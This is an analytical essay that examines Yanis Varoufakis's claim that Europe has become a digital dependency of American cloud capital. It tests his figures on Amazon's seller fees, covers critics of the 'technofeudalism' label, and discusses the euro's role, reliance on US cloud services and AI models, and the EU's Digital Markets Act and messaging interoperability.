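# Yanis Varoufakis on Europe as a Digital Colony of American Cloud Capital

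## What cloud capital is and how it collects rent

Yanis Varoufakis is a Greek economist who was his country's finance minister in 2015, during its debt crisis, and co-founded DiEM25 (the Democracy in Europe Movement 2025), a pan-European left-wing movement, a year later. In his book *Technofeudalism* (2023), he argues that a new form of capital has overtaken factories and machinery as the main source of economic power, and that its owners live more from rent than from profit. American and Chinese companies own nearly all of this capital, so he concludes that Europe pays the rent and loses its say over its own affairs. Whether that follows depends on what the new capital is and how much of its owners' income from it is really rent.

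### What it does

In *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (2025), an essay for the website UnHerd, Varoufakis defines cloud capital as algorithms, data centres and fibre-optic cables working as one network "to train you to train it". In this loop, a shopper's searches and purchases improve the recommendation software, better recommendations win the shopper's trust, and the shopper then follows more of them and supplies more data. The network's owner, whom Varoufakis calls a "cloudalist", controls what people find and gains some influence over what they want.

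He gave a fuller list in March 2024, in a speech to Australia's National Press Club, *Reversing Europe's and Australia's slide into irrelevance & insecurity*. He said cloud capital does six things at once, including grabbing people's attention and manufacturing their desires. Television advertising also did both, but only in one direction and in the same way for everybody. Cloud capital then sells people the goods that satisfy those desires, outside any actual market.

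The third item is odd, since Amazon looks very much like a market. Varoufakis means that buyers and sellers there cannot find or talk to one another except through Amazon's software. Two people typing the same words may see different results, and they cannot organise a boycott as the customers of an ordinary monopolist might. He therefore compares Amazon to Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, which matched producers with users and fixed prices afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon controls who sees an offer but lets independent sellers choose their own prices, which Soviet factories did not do.

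The fourth function is to direct paid workers, for instance in warehouses where devices track every movement and set its pace. Varoufakis does not think this is new; he says in the book that Charlie Chaplin's factory hand would have recognised it. The fifth function, which he cares about most, is to get users to add to cloud capital without pay, as they do whenever they post a video, review a purchase or carry a phone that reports a traffic jam to Google Maps. He calls these users cloud serfs. He argues that earlier capital grew only when somebody paid workers to build it, whereas cloud capital grows because billions of people contribute for nothing, often happily.

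Varoufakis supports the point by claiming that workers at conglomerates like General Motors collect about 80 per cent of their company's income in pay, while workers at Big Tech collect less than 1 per cent. The Big Tech figure cannot be right. Figures in the trade publication Modern Retail (2026) imply total Amazon sales of roughly $700 billion in 2025, and Amazon employs more than a million people, so 1 per cent would average at most $7,000 a year per worker. The unpaid contributions are real, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of them.

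Cloud capital's sixth function, merging with free digital payments, is still only a potential one in the West. The Chinese app WeChat already combines the two, but American platforms had not managed to do so by 2024 because, according to Varoufakis, Wall Street would not share its fees.

Henry Ford and Thomas Edison also sought monopolies, but Varoufakis argues that their capital made cars, turbines and electricity, while Jeff Bezos's makes nothing except the power to enclose buyers and sellers. He restated the distinction for Marxist readers in August 2026, in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026), written for the magazine Jacobin. In the longer version of that essay, *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026), he uses the terms he now prefers, calling a factory machine a "produced means of commodity production" and cloud capital a "produced means of behavioural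 modification".

Varoufakis counts machines as cloud capital only when they steer people, typically towards something that another company made. When Amazon rents out server space or Netflix sells a subscription, he treats the transaction as the ordinary sale of a commodity, even though the same hardware can also be used as cloud capital.

### Rent, and who pays it

Profit and rent look identical in a company's accounts, since both are what remains after costs. Varoufakis distinguishes them by whether competition can reduce them. Sony profited from the Walkman until imitators and then Apple's iPod cut into its earnings. A landlord's rent, by contrast, rises each year as other people improve the neighbourhood, even if the landlord does nothing.

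Cloud rent is the cut that a platform's owner takes from sellers who need the platform to reach customers. The first big case in the book is Apple's App Store. Apple let outside developers write programs for the iPhone and took 30 per cent of their revenue. A rival could build a better phone, but developers would not write for it until it had users, and users would not buy it without the programs. Varoufakis uses the term "vassal capitalist" for a conventional producer in the developers' position, who still employs people and makes things but needs the platform owner's permission to sell them.

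In WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), the interviewer asked Varoufakis whether an app store is just a shopping mall. He replied that a mall charges a fixed rent, so a shop that sells more keeps more, while Apple collects more with every sale. This contrast is weaker than he suggests, because many mall leases also include a percentage of turnover. A better contrast is that a shop can usually move outside the mall, while an app developer would find it harder to leave Apple's store.

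In the same interview he put cloud rent at between 35 and 40 per cent of GDP, which is far too high. According to Modern Retail, Amazon's total income from services to independent sellers, including delivery, was $172 billion worldwide in 2025. That is well under 1 per cent of American GDP, and cloud rent in the United States alone would have to be about sixty times as large to reach his figure. By August 2026 he was more careful, conceding that rents and profits are hard to separate empirically and that digital technology makes it harder.

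### An espresso machine for €100

His favourite example is someone whose espresso machine has just broken and who searches for a new one on Amazon. The software has years of that person's purchases to draw on and, he says, guides them towards the highest price they will accept. Amazon then collects "up to 40%" of that price. The manufacturer accepts this because it would otherwise disappear from the top search results.

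If a machine sells for €100 on Amazon, Amazon keeps as much as €40. If the machine cost €50 to make, a €40 cut reduces the maker's profit from €50 to €10. This is what Varoufakis means when he says the platform skims off most of the profit.

But a maker who sold the machine some other way would still have to ship it and advertise it. Amazon's commission alone is much lower than 40 per cent. Feedvisor, a company that sells software to Amazon merchants, puts it at 15 per cent in most categories. Amazon's notice of European fees for 2026 lists the same rate for home products, reduced to 8 per cent for items up to €20. Repricer's *What it Costs to Sell on Amazon in 2026* (2026) puts the total at 30 to 45 per cent of the selling price after delivery, storage, returns and advertising, and Modern Retail puts it at roughly half of revenue on a typical transaction. Varoufakis's 40 per cent is therefore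 a fair figure for what sellers pay Amazon, but a poor measure of rent, because it includes delivery and advertising.

A rough split is possible. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers*, an analysis of American data from 2026, assumes that a high-volume seller spends 10 per cent of revenue on advertising. Combined with the 15 per cent commission and Repricer's total, that gives something like this:

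| Payment to Amazon | On a €100 sale | What the seller gets for it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | €15 | A listing, payment handling, access to Amazon's customers |
| Advertising | about €10 | A better position in the search results |
| Delivery, storage and returns | €5 to €20 | Physical work that somebody has to do |

The first two lines, about €25, come closest to cloud rent, though some of that money covers real costs such as running the site and processing payments. Some of the delivery money also belongs with the rent. The Dutch research group SOMO (2023) reported that competition investigations in Italy and across the EU had exposed how Amazon used its power over sellers to push them into buying its logistics in order to be visible to buyers. Those sellers' delivery fees pay for a place in the search results as well as for delivery. Modern Retail likewise describes delivery and advertising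 as optional services that most sellers consider necessary.

Any growth in rent has been in those optional charges. Ina Steiner, who covers online selling, reported in February 2023, citing Marketplace Pulse, that Amazon's total take had risen from 40 to 50 per cent of seller revenue in five years while the transaction fee had not changed. *Amazon's European chokehold*, by SOMO, found that Amazon's listing and logistics fees from independent sellers in Europe tripled from €7.6 billion in 2017 to €23.5 billion in 2022. That total mixes commission with delivery and partly reflects higher sales, so it is a better measure of how much European trade passes through Amazon than of how much rent Amazon collects.

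Sellers, the vassals in Varoufakis's account, mostly stay on Amazon. Among the American sellers most unhappy with its fees, Marketplace Pulse found 24 per cent reducing their reliance on the site and 42 per cent increasing it. This is unsurprising, since Amazon has 70 per cent of sales on online marketplaces. Amazon also depends on independent sellers, who account for 62 per cent of the units it sells, and the number of active ones on its American site fell from 584,000 to 500,000 between January 2025 and March 2026. When some of them planned an advertising boycott that April over a billing change, Amazon postponed the change the day before the boycott, though Marketplace Pulse attributes this more to the pending antitrust case than to the threat to revenue.

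### Is it feudalism?

Few of Varoufakis's critics deny that platforms extract something. One conservative reviewer, in *Two reviews of Technofeudalism by conservative publications* (2024), conceded that Apple's 30 per cent cut is a real obstacle to a more vibrant internet, "but feudalism it ain't". *Technofeudalism*, an article in the socialist newspaper Green Left, described Facebook as an advertising platform in the same business as television. Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, suspected that writers use the feudal label because it shocks people and makes a good meme.

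Boris Kagarlitsky, a Russian Marxist serving five years in a penal colony for opposing the war on Ukraine, makes the most detailed case that Varoufakis has feudalism wrong. In *Yanis Varoufakis's 'Technofeudalism'*, a review written in the colony, Kagarlitsky (2026) agrees with virtually every sentence of the diagnosis but disputes the comparison with feudalism. Medieval lords took labour and produce directly from peasants. They held land conditionally, with king, lord and village each having rights in it, and their vassals owed military service more than money. Cash rent spread when bourgeois relations were already breaking up that order. Kagarlitsky therefore sees a company that pays Amazon for space as simply a tenant.

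He finds the comparison of users to serfs even less convincing, because nobody forces people to post and users of Western platforms can still leave, as many users of X did after Elon Musk bought it. Russian serfdom, he says, fully triumphed only when the state abolished Yuriev Day, the period each year when peasants could change landlords.

Andrea Komlosy (2026) raises a different objection in *Rezension*, her review for the German magazine Surplus, published in late November under the headline "strong diagnosis, wrong concept". She argues that there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. A company that spends heavily on buildings and machines to earn a return is doing what capitalists have always done.

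Varoufakis had already granted much of this in his August essay, where he says that history has not gone into reverse, that rents are as old as capitalism, and that the big platforms invest as ruthlessly as Edison did. He answers the point about users' freedom to leave by saying that Marxists have never been impressed by formal freedom. A worker can quit any job and still have to work for somebody. Users can also quit any platform, but the more they post, rate and buy there, the harder it becomes to leave.

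The reply has force. But in the same essay he dismisses the rival idea of "surveillance capitalism", arguing that the change cannot have been so deep if a law giving people ownership of their data would dissolve it. He also told WIRED that he could leave X without losing a million followers if the law required interoperability, meaning that users of one service could reach users of another. If legislation can make a fief that much easier to leave, then by his standard the fief may not be a new mode of production either.

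His mathematics points the same way. The essay's appendix divides the economy into a productive department, which creates all value, and a technofeudal one, which takes part of it. With π for the rate of profit, ρ for the rate of cloud rent, and π₀ and ρ₀ for threshold values of each, the model is a pair of equations:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ₀)

dρ/dt = β(π₀ − π)

The positive constants α and β set the speed of adjustment. When profits are high, cloud capital over-accumulates and the rate of rent falls. When the rate of rent is high, capital leaves production and the profit rate of what remains rises. The two rates cycle forever in a closed loop, like predator and prey populations. Varoufakis predicts that both will eventually collapse towards zero, but the equations alone do not produce that result. It comes from a further hypothesis that the thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates. In every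 version, the rent comes out of value that capitalist production has created, so cloud capital needs that production to survive, as a parasite, in Varoufakis's image, needs a living host.

The remaining dispute is about naming. In 2023 Varoufakis wrote that capitalism "is now dead". By 2026 he was calling the present order both capitalist and technofeudal, and he said that choosing between the words was a matter of judgement and that either choice was defensible. His best argument for a new word is that Adam Smith proclaimed a new commercial society in the 1770s, when the feudal part of the British economy was still the larger one, and that the early name helped people see what was happening. This supports using a new name but does little to show that the name should include "feudalism".

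### What the claim about Europe needs

Suppose the espresso machine's maker is in Milan and the buyer is in Munich. A company in Seattle decides whether the buyer sees the machine, and it charges the maker about €25 for access and visibility. This is a European problem only if companies outside Europe own the platforms that sellers cannot avoid and can charge more than their services cost. An ordinary capitalist monopoly would meet both conditions. Much of the delivery money pays drivers and warehouse staff in Europe, which is another reason not to count it as rent.

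Varoufakis told his Australian audience that cloud capital sits in the United States and China and "nowhere else", but later in the speech he said only that no other country has it in substantial quantities. Kagarlitsky, who rejects the feudal vocabulary, accepts that Europe has nothing comparable to Amazon, Google or Meta, and would add only Russia's Yandex to the list of local successes. The argument about Europe therefore does not require capitalism to have ended. But it covers less than Varoufakis sometimes wants. By his own 2026 definitions, a ministry that rents servers from Amazon is buying a commodity, so the danger in that dependence has to come from something other than cloud rent.

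## Why Europe has so little cloud capital and what follows

Varoufakis argues that Europe lacks cloud capital because of how it built the euro. He told his Canberra audience in March 2024 that Europe had created a central bank with no common treasury behind it, and had left nineteen national treasuries to rescue nineteen banking systems without a central bank to fund them. After the financial crisis of 2008, bank losses, unpayable debts and stagnation made one another worse. Businesses stopped investing, so Europe built hardly any cloud capital of its own.

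Varoufakis said Europe's lack of cloud capital was a little like trying to get through the 19th century without steam engines. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because a Belgian mill owner who bought an English steam engine could run it as he liked, while a Belgian company that sells through Amazon never gets control of the platform.

He described the middle of the chain in more detail in *Yanis Varoufakis on What Comes After Capitalism*, a podcast interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. America rescued its banks by printing money, he said, while Europe taxed its poorer citizens to rescue its own banks. By the time the European Central Bank started printing on a large scale, around 2015, austerity had left customers with little to spend. In his illustration, Deutsche Bank offers Volkswagen billions for free. Volkswagen's managers see that people could never afford a rival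 to the Tesla, so they use the money to buy back Volkswagen's own shares.

His dates for the investment strike vary. In Canberra he said it had lasted a quarter of a century, which would put its start at the launch of the euro in 1999, nine years before the crisis he blames for it. In *The Economics of Europe's Descent into Warmongering* (2025), a speech at the European Parliament, he spoke of fifteen years of "zero net productive investment". Fifteen years fits his explanation better, but "zero" is an exaggeration. Net investment is what remains after replacing worn-out buildings and equipment, and in the euro zone only government net investment fell to around zero, in the mid-2010s. Private companies kept adding to their capital, though slowly.

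### The $35 trillion

Varoufakis also argues that printed money financed America's cloud capital. He told New Left Review that capitalist states printed $35 trillion between 2009 and 2023, and that Big Tech was the only sector able to turn the money into capital goods. In Canberra he attributed the whole sum to the G7 central banks. That figure looks high, since the balance sheets of the American, European, Japanese and British central banks grew by roughly $20 trillion between 2008 and their peak in 2022. He may be counting bonds that the banks bought to replace older ones.

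Central banks funded cloud capital indirectly, by buying bonds from financiers, which pushed interest rates down and share prices up. Varoufakis told the Turkish journalist Emir Berke Yaşar, in *Yanis Varoufakis Medyascope'a konuştu (2)* (2026), that conventional capitalists then held on to their inflated paper wealth, while Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and the other cloudalists used theirs to build server farms, cables and AI laboratories. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion lends this some support. Facebook paid mostly in its own shares, and a higher share price meant it needed fewer of them.

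But he also made a far more exact claim in the Canberra speech and in a video essay a month earlier: nine of every ten dollars that went into creating Facebook came from central banks. He gave no source either time. The closest he came was in a Sydney talk, which the Australia Institute reported in *Tax the cloud to peg back techno-lords*, where he said that he had tried to trace the money and that 90 per cent of the part "actually invested in capital" went into Big Tech.

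Even if the Sydney claim is right, it does not support the one about Facebook. If $1 trillion of the printed money ended up in new capital and Big Tech received $900 billion of it, Facebook could still have got most of its own funds from advertisers, and it largely did. It opened in 2004, was making a profit before it sold shares to the public in 2012, and issued its first bonds only in 2022. Easy money made Facebook's growth cheaper, but the nine-in-ten figure is almost certainly wrong.

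### What the euro leaves unexplained

The European Central Bank also printed money, and Varoufakis told Mounk that at one point it printed more than the Federal Reserve. So printed money cannot by itself explain why America has cloud capital and Europe does not. Neither can austerity, which he says governments imposed across the West. In his book, General Electric and Volkswagen both take the free money and buy back their own shares.

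In 2008, America had a group of companies already building cloud capital, and Europe did not. Amazon was founded in 1994 and Google in 1998, and Varoufakis himself dates the beginnings of cloud capital to the late 1990s. The euro's flaws did their damage a decade later, so they cannot explain why Europe was behind, though they may help to explain why it never caught up.

Mounk also objected that rich European countries outside the euro, such as Britain and Norway, have not grown much faster than those inside it. Varoufakis replied that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had fused their industries with Germany's and slowed down when Germany did. He explained Britain separately and did not discuss Scandinavia. In Britain, he said, Margaret Thatcher had closed down industry to break the unions and replaced it with finance and a property boom. That may be true, but it means that a country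 can fail to build cloud capital even outside the euro.

Varoufakis's own theory explains Europe's lack of cloud capital better than the euro does. If cloud capital grows through its users' unpaid work, a platform that attracts users first keeps improving while its rivals wait for theirs. American companies could start in one enormous market with one main language, while a start-up in Lisbon faced a new language at almost every border, along with different tax and consumer rules. It also had more trouble raising venture capital, the money investors put into risky young companies in the hope that one of them becomes hugely successful.

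In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi put much of the blame on obstacles like these, and above all on a fragmented market in which innovative companies struggle to grow. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, an analysis for the Centre for European Reform, Zach Meyers (2026) likewise calls for deeper capital markets, more flexible labour rules and an easier path for companies to expand across the EU.

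Varoufakis told the European Parliament meeting that Draghi's report had joined earlier grand plans in "History's Dustbin". But Draghi, who had launched the money-printing as head of the European Central Bank, wanted the EU to borrow jointly to invest, as Varoufakis did. Varoufakis complains that EU leaders refused the political union that could support such borrowing, so the money never came.

They differ more over why private companies held back. Varoufakis says customers were too poor, whereas Draghi and Meyers point to barriers that stop companies from growing. Europe had plenty of customers for cloud computing, the renting of storage, processing power and software over the internet, but American companies won them. According to Meyers, European providers' share of their home market fell from nearly 30 per cent in 2017 to about half that in 2026. This is evidence against Varoufakis's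 austerity explanation, at least for this industry.

### Paying for it and relying on it

The amount of rent Europe pays abroad is hard to establish because SOMO's total for Amazon's European fees includes delivery. Spending on cloud computing is easier to estimate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of the European market, according to Meyers, who expects that market to reach €200 billion by 2028. If their share holds, about €140 billion a year would go to the three companies.

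Almost none of that spending is cloud rent, though, since Varoufakis treats rented computing as an ordinary purchase. Meyers notes that many European suppliers cannot yet match the Americans on features or value for money, which gives customers ordinary reasons to buy from American companies. The bill matters to Europe's trade balance, but it is little evidence for or against technofeudalism.

Varoufakis argues that cloud rent is hollowing out European manufacturing. In his video essay he blames Germany's industrial decline on the shift to electric cars, which he thinks will make money more from tracking drivers than from precision engineering. He told Mounk that Tesla would very soon earn more from drivers' data than from spare parts. That is a forecast, while Volkswagen already faces more familiar competition from Chinese companies that make good electric cars for less.

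Governments are customers too. Sven Hilbig, who works on trade and digital policy at the German Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, and the journalist Ingo Dachwitz report in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech* (2026) that Germany's public administration runs almost entirely on Microsoft software. The federal government pays at least €1 billion a year for the licences, or about €12 per resident. That cost is bearable, and replacing software that nearly every office uses would be much harder than continuing to pay it.

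The same imbalance exists across the EU. Meyers counts at least €10.8 billion in agreements between member states and the American cloud companies. The European Commission recently spent €180 million, one sixtieth as much, on "sovereign" cloud services, which are meant to be safe from foreign control. Even then, the Commission found no European company that could do without hardware under non-European control.

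This reliance gives Washington a way to apply pressure. When the United States imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, judges lost access to electronic payments and other services they used every day. In 2010 American payment companies, under pressure from Washington, stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, so Europeans could not donate.

The most striking case came in the summer of 2026, when Washington prohibited the American AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, because officials feared that people would use them for cyberattacks. Meyers, writing on 7 July, treated the ban as the latest reminder of how heavily Europe depends on technology that somebody else can withdraw. By November Anthropic had put a newer version of Fable on general release. However long the interruption lasted, it showed how easily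 the American government could cut off European customers, who had no say in the matter, by giving an order to an American company.

The court's judges and Anthropic's customers lost services that they, or their employers, had been using in the ordinary way. They had not been paying cloud rent in Varoufakis's sense, so the best evidence that Europe is at Washington's mercy does not depend on his theory of cloud capital. It fits the older idea that a customer with one supplier is in a weak position, and a weaker one if the supplier's government is hostile. Meyers argues that every country, including the United States, depends on others for some technology, but that Europe has too little to withhold in return.

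### Between the dollar and the yuan

In Canberra, Varoufakis blamed Europe's decline on its lack of cloud capital and on what he calls the "New Cold War" between the United States and China. He said this conflict was upending Europe's business models. He dates it from Donald Trump's ban on the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, which Joe Biden followed with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

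Varoufakis thinks these measures respond to a threat to the dollar. He argues that American power rests on control of international payments, for which the rest of the world pays, and that the free payments built into Chinese apps such as WeChat could one day let people bypass the dollar. He therefore sees two technofeudal blocs, one collecting its rents in dollars and the other in yuan. He rejects the usual explanations for the measures. Washington brought China into the World Trade Organization despite its claim to Taiwan, he says, and a country that lives on exports and imported energy has no reason to threaten shipping routes.

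The payments argument is plausible as one motive but less convincing as the whole explanation, since Varoufakis admits that few people use the yuan "superhighway". Biden's restrictions also targeted chips, and advanced chips have military uses whatever currency people pay in.

The exact motive matters less to Europe than the effect. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. They are the closest thing Europe has to a technology that others cannot replace. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. This supports Varoufakis's complaint about servility better than anything he said about steam engines, because Europe had the technology and Washington still influenced who could buy it.

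He also told New Left Review that China did not want a world of two blocs and would prefer to share power among several trading partners. He said this would require a common monetary system for the BRICS countries, the group that includes Brazil, Russia and India, and that most of them were not ready for one. If he is right, Europe cannot expect a third bloc to make its choice easier.

### AI after DeepSeek

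In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that performed about as well as the ones behind ChatGPT, and American technology shares fell sharply. Varoufakis (2025), in *Cloud Capital vs AI*, argued that DeepSeek had ruined the business of selling AI by subscription, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because a free competitor can take the customers. He argued that it had left Amazon's kind of business untouched. Amazon charges nothing for asking its voice assistant Alexa to order milk, and earns its money from the sales that Alexa steers its way, so a cheaper chatbot does it no harm.

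Varoufakis thought the news was bad for Europe too. Free translation would undercut the German company DeepL, he wrote, and so Europe's "morsels of cloud capital" had lost their market value. But DeepL sells translations, so by the distinction he drew in the same essay, it is a commodity business like ChatGPT rather than cloud capital.

He refined the argument a year later in *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026). He said that AI subscriptions were a bubble, because costs were rising exponentially and revenue roughly linearly, and that AI companies would have to start collecting cloud rent or fail. His example of cloud rent was Instacart, the American grocery platform, which he accused of using AI to personalise prices so much that shoppers could no longer compare them.

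It is too early to judge the forecast. At the end of 2026, OpenAI was still selling subscriptions and still losing money overall. The idea that AI services are easily replaced has held up badly. Varoufakis wrote in February that a ChatGPT subscription is a commodity like a subscription to The New York Times. Four months later, the US government was treating access to the best models as a matter of national security. Keeping foreigners away from Fable and Mythos could make sense only if they couldn't get the same abilities for free from DeepSeek or a similar company.

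Companies can also gain power in AI by renting out computers, without steering shoppers or collecting cloud rent. In the February essay, Varoufakis says that a few giant data-centre owners control what everybody else needs to build serious AI, and so influence its cost and direction. Alessio Giussani (2026), introducing an interview with the economist Cecilia Rikap in *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants*, similarly writes that the AI boom is speeding up the whole economy's migration to the cloud. The distinction between AI services and cloud capital explains why Alexa makes money differently from ChatGPT, but it is a poor guide to which of them Europe should worry about losing.

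### Is Europe a colony?

Varoufakis describes Europe's position in strong terms, but he does not call Europe a colony in his main speeches on the subject. In Canberra in March 2024, he spoke of Europe's "servility" to Washington's agenda and its slide into "servitude". At the European Parliament in June 2025, he said that American planners had designed the EU to be subservient from the start. In the book, he uses "vassals" for businesses, not countries.

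In 2025, Germany's conservative culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, used the phrase "digital colonialism" to describe AI companies training their models on European works without permission. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in *America can switch off the world's AI*, a Euronews opinion piece from 30 June 2026, that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

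Hilbig and Dachwitz, who wrote a book on digital colonialism, accept that Europe's dependence is large but think "colony" is the wrong word. Their main objection is that Europe profits from colonial relations in the same industry. About three quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries for phones and data centres, comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. King Leopold II of Belgium ran a murderous regime there to extract ivory and rubber, and European mining companies work there today alongside Chinese and North American ones. Child labour and deadly accidents are well documented, yet the EU made the country a strategic partner for raw materials in 2023. Some of Europe's discarded electronics end up on dumps in Ghana, where people, including children, take them apart without protective clothing.

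They also object that playing the victim hides Europe's way out of a dependence it brought on itself. They borrow a phrase from Immanuel Kant, who described enlightenment as people's escape from an immaturity they had brought on themselves.

Varoufakis answers much of this criticism. He blames European leaders for the euro, for austerity and for wasting the crisis of 2008, which he calls the greatest opportunity to end dependence on the United States. Nor does he present Europe as innocent. In the same speech to the European Parliament meeting, he named Belgium's crimes in the Congo and the German genocide in Namibia, and accused Europe's ruling class of still profiting from imperialism. But his claim that Washington designed the EU to be subservient fits poorly with blaming European leaders, because it makes the dependence look less like a European choice.

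The objection is stronger against his account of who builds cloud capital. Varoufakis told New Left Review that unpaid users manufacture it "largely, if not fully". Hilbig and Dachwitz, citing the World Bank, say that between 154 and 435 million people work behind the scenes of digital services, most of them in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines. They label data, correct AI models and remove violent posts, usually for low pay. Some work for European outsourcing companies.

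## Why Varoufakis thinks regulation will not free Europe

In *Big Tech Cannot Be Regulated* (2023), a column for Project Syndicate, Varoufakis argues that efforts to regulate the platforms are bound to fail. If he is right, Europe cannot make up for having few platforms of its own by setting the terms on which American ones operate. Antitrust law exists to stop big companies from overcharging, he says, but Big Tech's services are free. Breaking up the platforms would enrage users, who like them because everybody is there. To remove that advantage, regulators would have to make it possible for people to take their posts, friends and followers elsewhere, which he calls "a virtually impossible technical feat". Above all, he argues, cloud capital shapes what people want, so regulators can do little once we have "forfeited full ownership of our minds".

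Varoufakis was writing about the United States. His column discusses the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and it names no European law. But the EU has since tried some of what he thought could not work, mainly through the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Since March 2024, the DMA has set rules for what the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers, must and must not do, without regulators having to win an antitrust case first. By April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the law covered seven companies and 23 of their services. Six of the seven are American-owned, and the other is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

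### Prices and break-ups

Varoufakis largely rebuts his own argument about prices when he says, in the same column, that a platform's customers are the businesses that pay to reach its users, and that Amazon and Facebook charge them "an arm and a leg". This cloud rent is a price that regulators can examine. His fallback argument is that regulators would have to defend capitalists against companies that voters like, which he calls "a huge ask".

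In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €430 million because its app store rules stopped developers from steering users, free of charge, to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). Those rules protected something very close to cloud rent. Removing them helps both developers and users, so the public has no obvious reason to side with Google.

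Varoufakis's claim about angry users is better supported. The University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales (2022), in *Regulating big tech*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, also counts the ability to mobilise customers among the sources of Big Tech's political power. Google tried something similar after the July fine, when its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said it was having to remove search features that "Europeans love".

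But a break-up does not have to divide a network. Meta could sell Instagram and WhatsApp, both of which it bought, without separating anyone from their friends. Cory Doctorow, a writer and technology activist, would start with advertising. He told Bleyer-Simon in an interview for the Green European Journal that the big platforms run the marketplace for adverts while also representing the buyers and the sellers, and keep about half of every advertising dollar. Fees used to be 10 to 15 per cent. Few users would notice if Google had to sell part of that business. Users also had little to do with why Khan's old agency failed to split up Meta. It lost because a judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly.

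### Leaving without losing your friends

A network effect makes a service more useful to each user as more people join. Varoufakis says the American government easily dealt with the telephone company AT&T's network effect by banning the company from charging more for calls to other companies' customers, but could not do the same to Facebook or X.

Zingales uses the telephone to argue the opposite. He says people still need their friends to own phones but no longer care which company those friends use. The network effect benefits the whole industry, and a single company can keep it to itself only by shutting others out. He would therefore require platforms to provide an open interface, a published method for other companies' software to exchange data with theirs. The EU already requires this of banks.

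Doctorow points to Facebook's early days, when it offered people a tool that logged into their accounts on MySpace, then the bigger network, fetched their messages and sent back their replies. They could join Facebook without losing contact with anyone on MySpace. Facebook later went to court to stop others from doing the same to it, and Zingales describes how it defeated Power Ventures, a small company that let people manage several social networks in one place. Doctorow concludes that users are stuck because of policy, which governments can change.

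Part of the disagreement is about what people need in order to leave a platform. Suppose Anna wants to leave Facebook for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. She needs her old posts, and under the DMA she can already download them or transfer them to another company. The Commission says more than 40 companies have built the new data transfers into their services. Anna also needs to keep in touch with friends who stay on Facebook. For that, Facebook and Mastodon would have to exchange messages, which the DMA does not require of social networks.

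Interoperability between social networks is hard to call impossible, because people on different Mastodon servers follow one another every day and can take their followers along if they change servers. Varoufakis himself seems to have softened his view by 2024, when he told WIRED that a law could make this possible for him on X.

Zingales makes it sound too easy, though. Facebook once had a fairly open interface, and a personality quiz app collected data through it on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Anna's friends may not want their holiday photos on a server they know nothing about. A good law would need safeguards against this, and platforms could use them as an excuse to shut out competitors. Doctorow expects Facebook to block or slow down its competitors and say it was protecting users.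 He says the competitors would be out of business by the time regulators had worked out whether that was true.

### WhatsApp opens a little

The DMA does require interoperability for messaging. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger must let other apps connect to them for free if they serve users in the EU, go through Meta's onboarding process and use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The requirement applies first to individual chats, then to group chats two years after the Commission designates a service, and to calls after four years.

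The obligation took effect in March 2024. Twenty months later, Meta announced its first two partners, the small apps BirdyChat and Haiket, in *Messaging Interoperability* (2025). Their users could exchange texts, pictures, voice messages, videos and files with people on WhatsApp. Group chats opened only in December 2026, as Stan reported in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (2026), and at first only BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, supported them. Meta had said that groups would wait until its partners were ready. No major competitor has connected. Signal and Threema, which attract people who care about privacy, said early on that they did not want to, so Meta is not the only reason so few apps have joined.

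WhatsApp users also have to switch the feature on. If one parent in a school class wants to use Balsio, the parents on WhatsApp can join a group with her only if each has switched it on. Most people in her position would probably keep WhatsApp.

Still, the messages get through with their encryption intact. Doctorow had thought messaging was the wrong place to start, because a small technical error could expose private conversations and even endanger lives, while opening social media would be "relatively straightforward". If he is right that messaging is harder, WhatsApp is good evidence against Varoufakis's "virtually impossible".

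But every member of a chat receives every message, whereas on a social network the company's software decides who sees what. Facebook could accept Anna's posts from Mastodon and rank them so low that none of her friends saw them, much as a seller can be listed on Amazon but never seen by buyers. A law opening social networks would also have to cover ranking, and there is no experience of that from WhatsApp.

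In April 2026 the Commission decided that it was too early to extend the obligation to social networks. It said that the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to judge, and cited a contractor's study that found limited demand and greater technical complexity than in messaging. The American digital-rights group EFF replied in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) that large-scale demand will not appear until people see progress. This is persuasive because few people ask for a service they have never seen. The messaging trial is unlikely to provide much more evidence with only two little-known apps, though waiting would be reasonable if it were bigger.

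### Laws against steering

Varoufakis has an answer to Doctorow and Zingales. He writes in the column that Big Tech's greatest source of power is its ability to modify behaviour, rather than the difficulty of imposing interoperability. He does not say so there, but he would probably add that ten competing platforms would train their users as much as one would. Competition from TikTok, for example, made Instagram more like TikTok. But if people could leave a platform without losing contact with their friends, some could choose a service that did not try to steer them.

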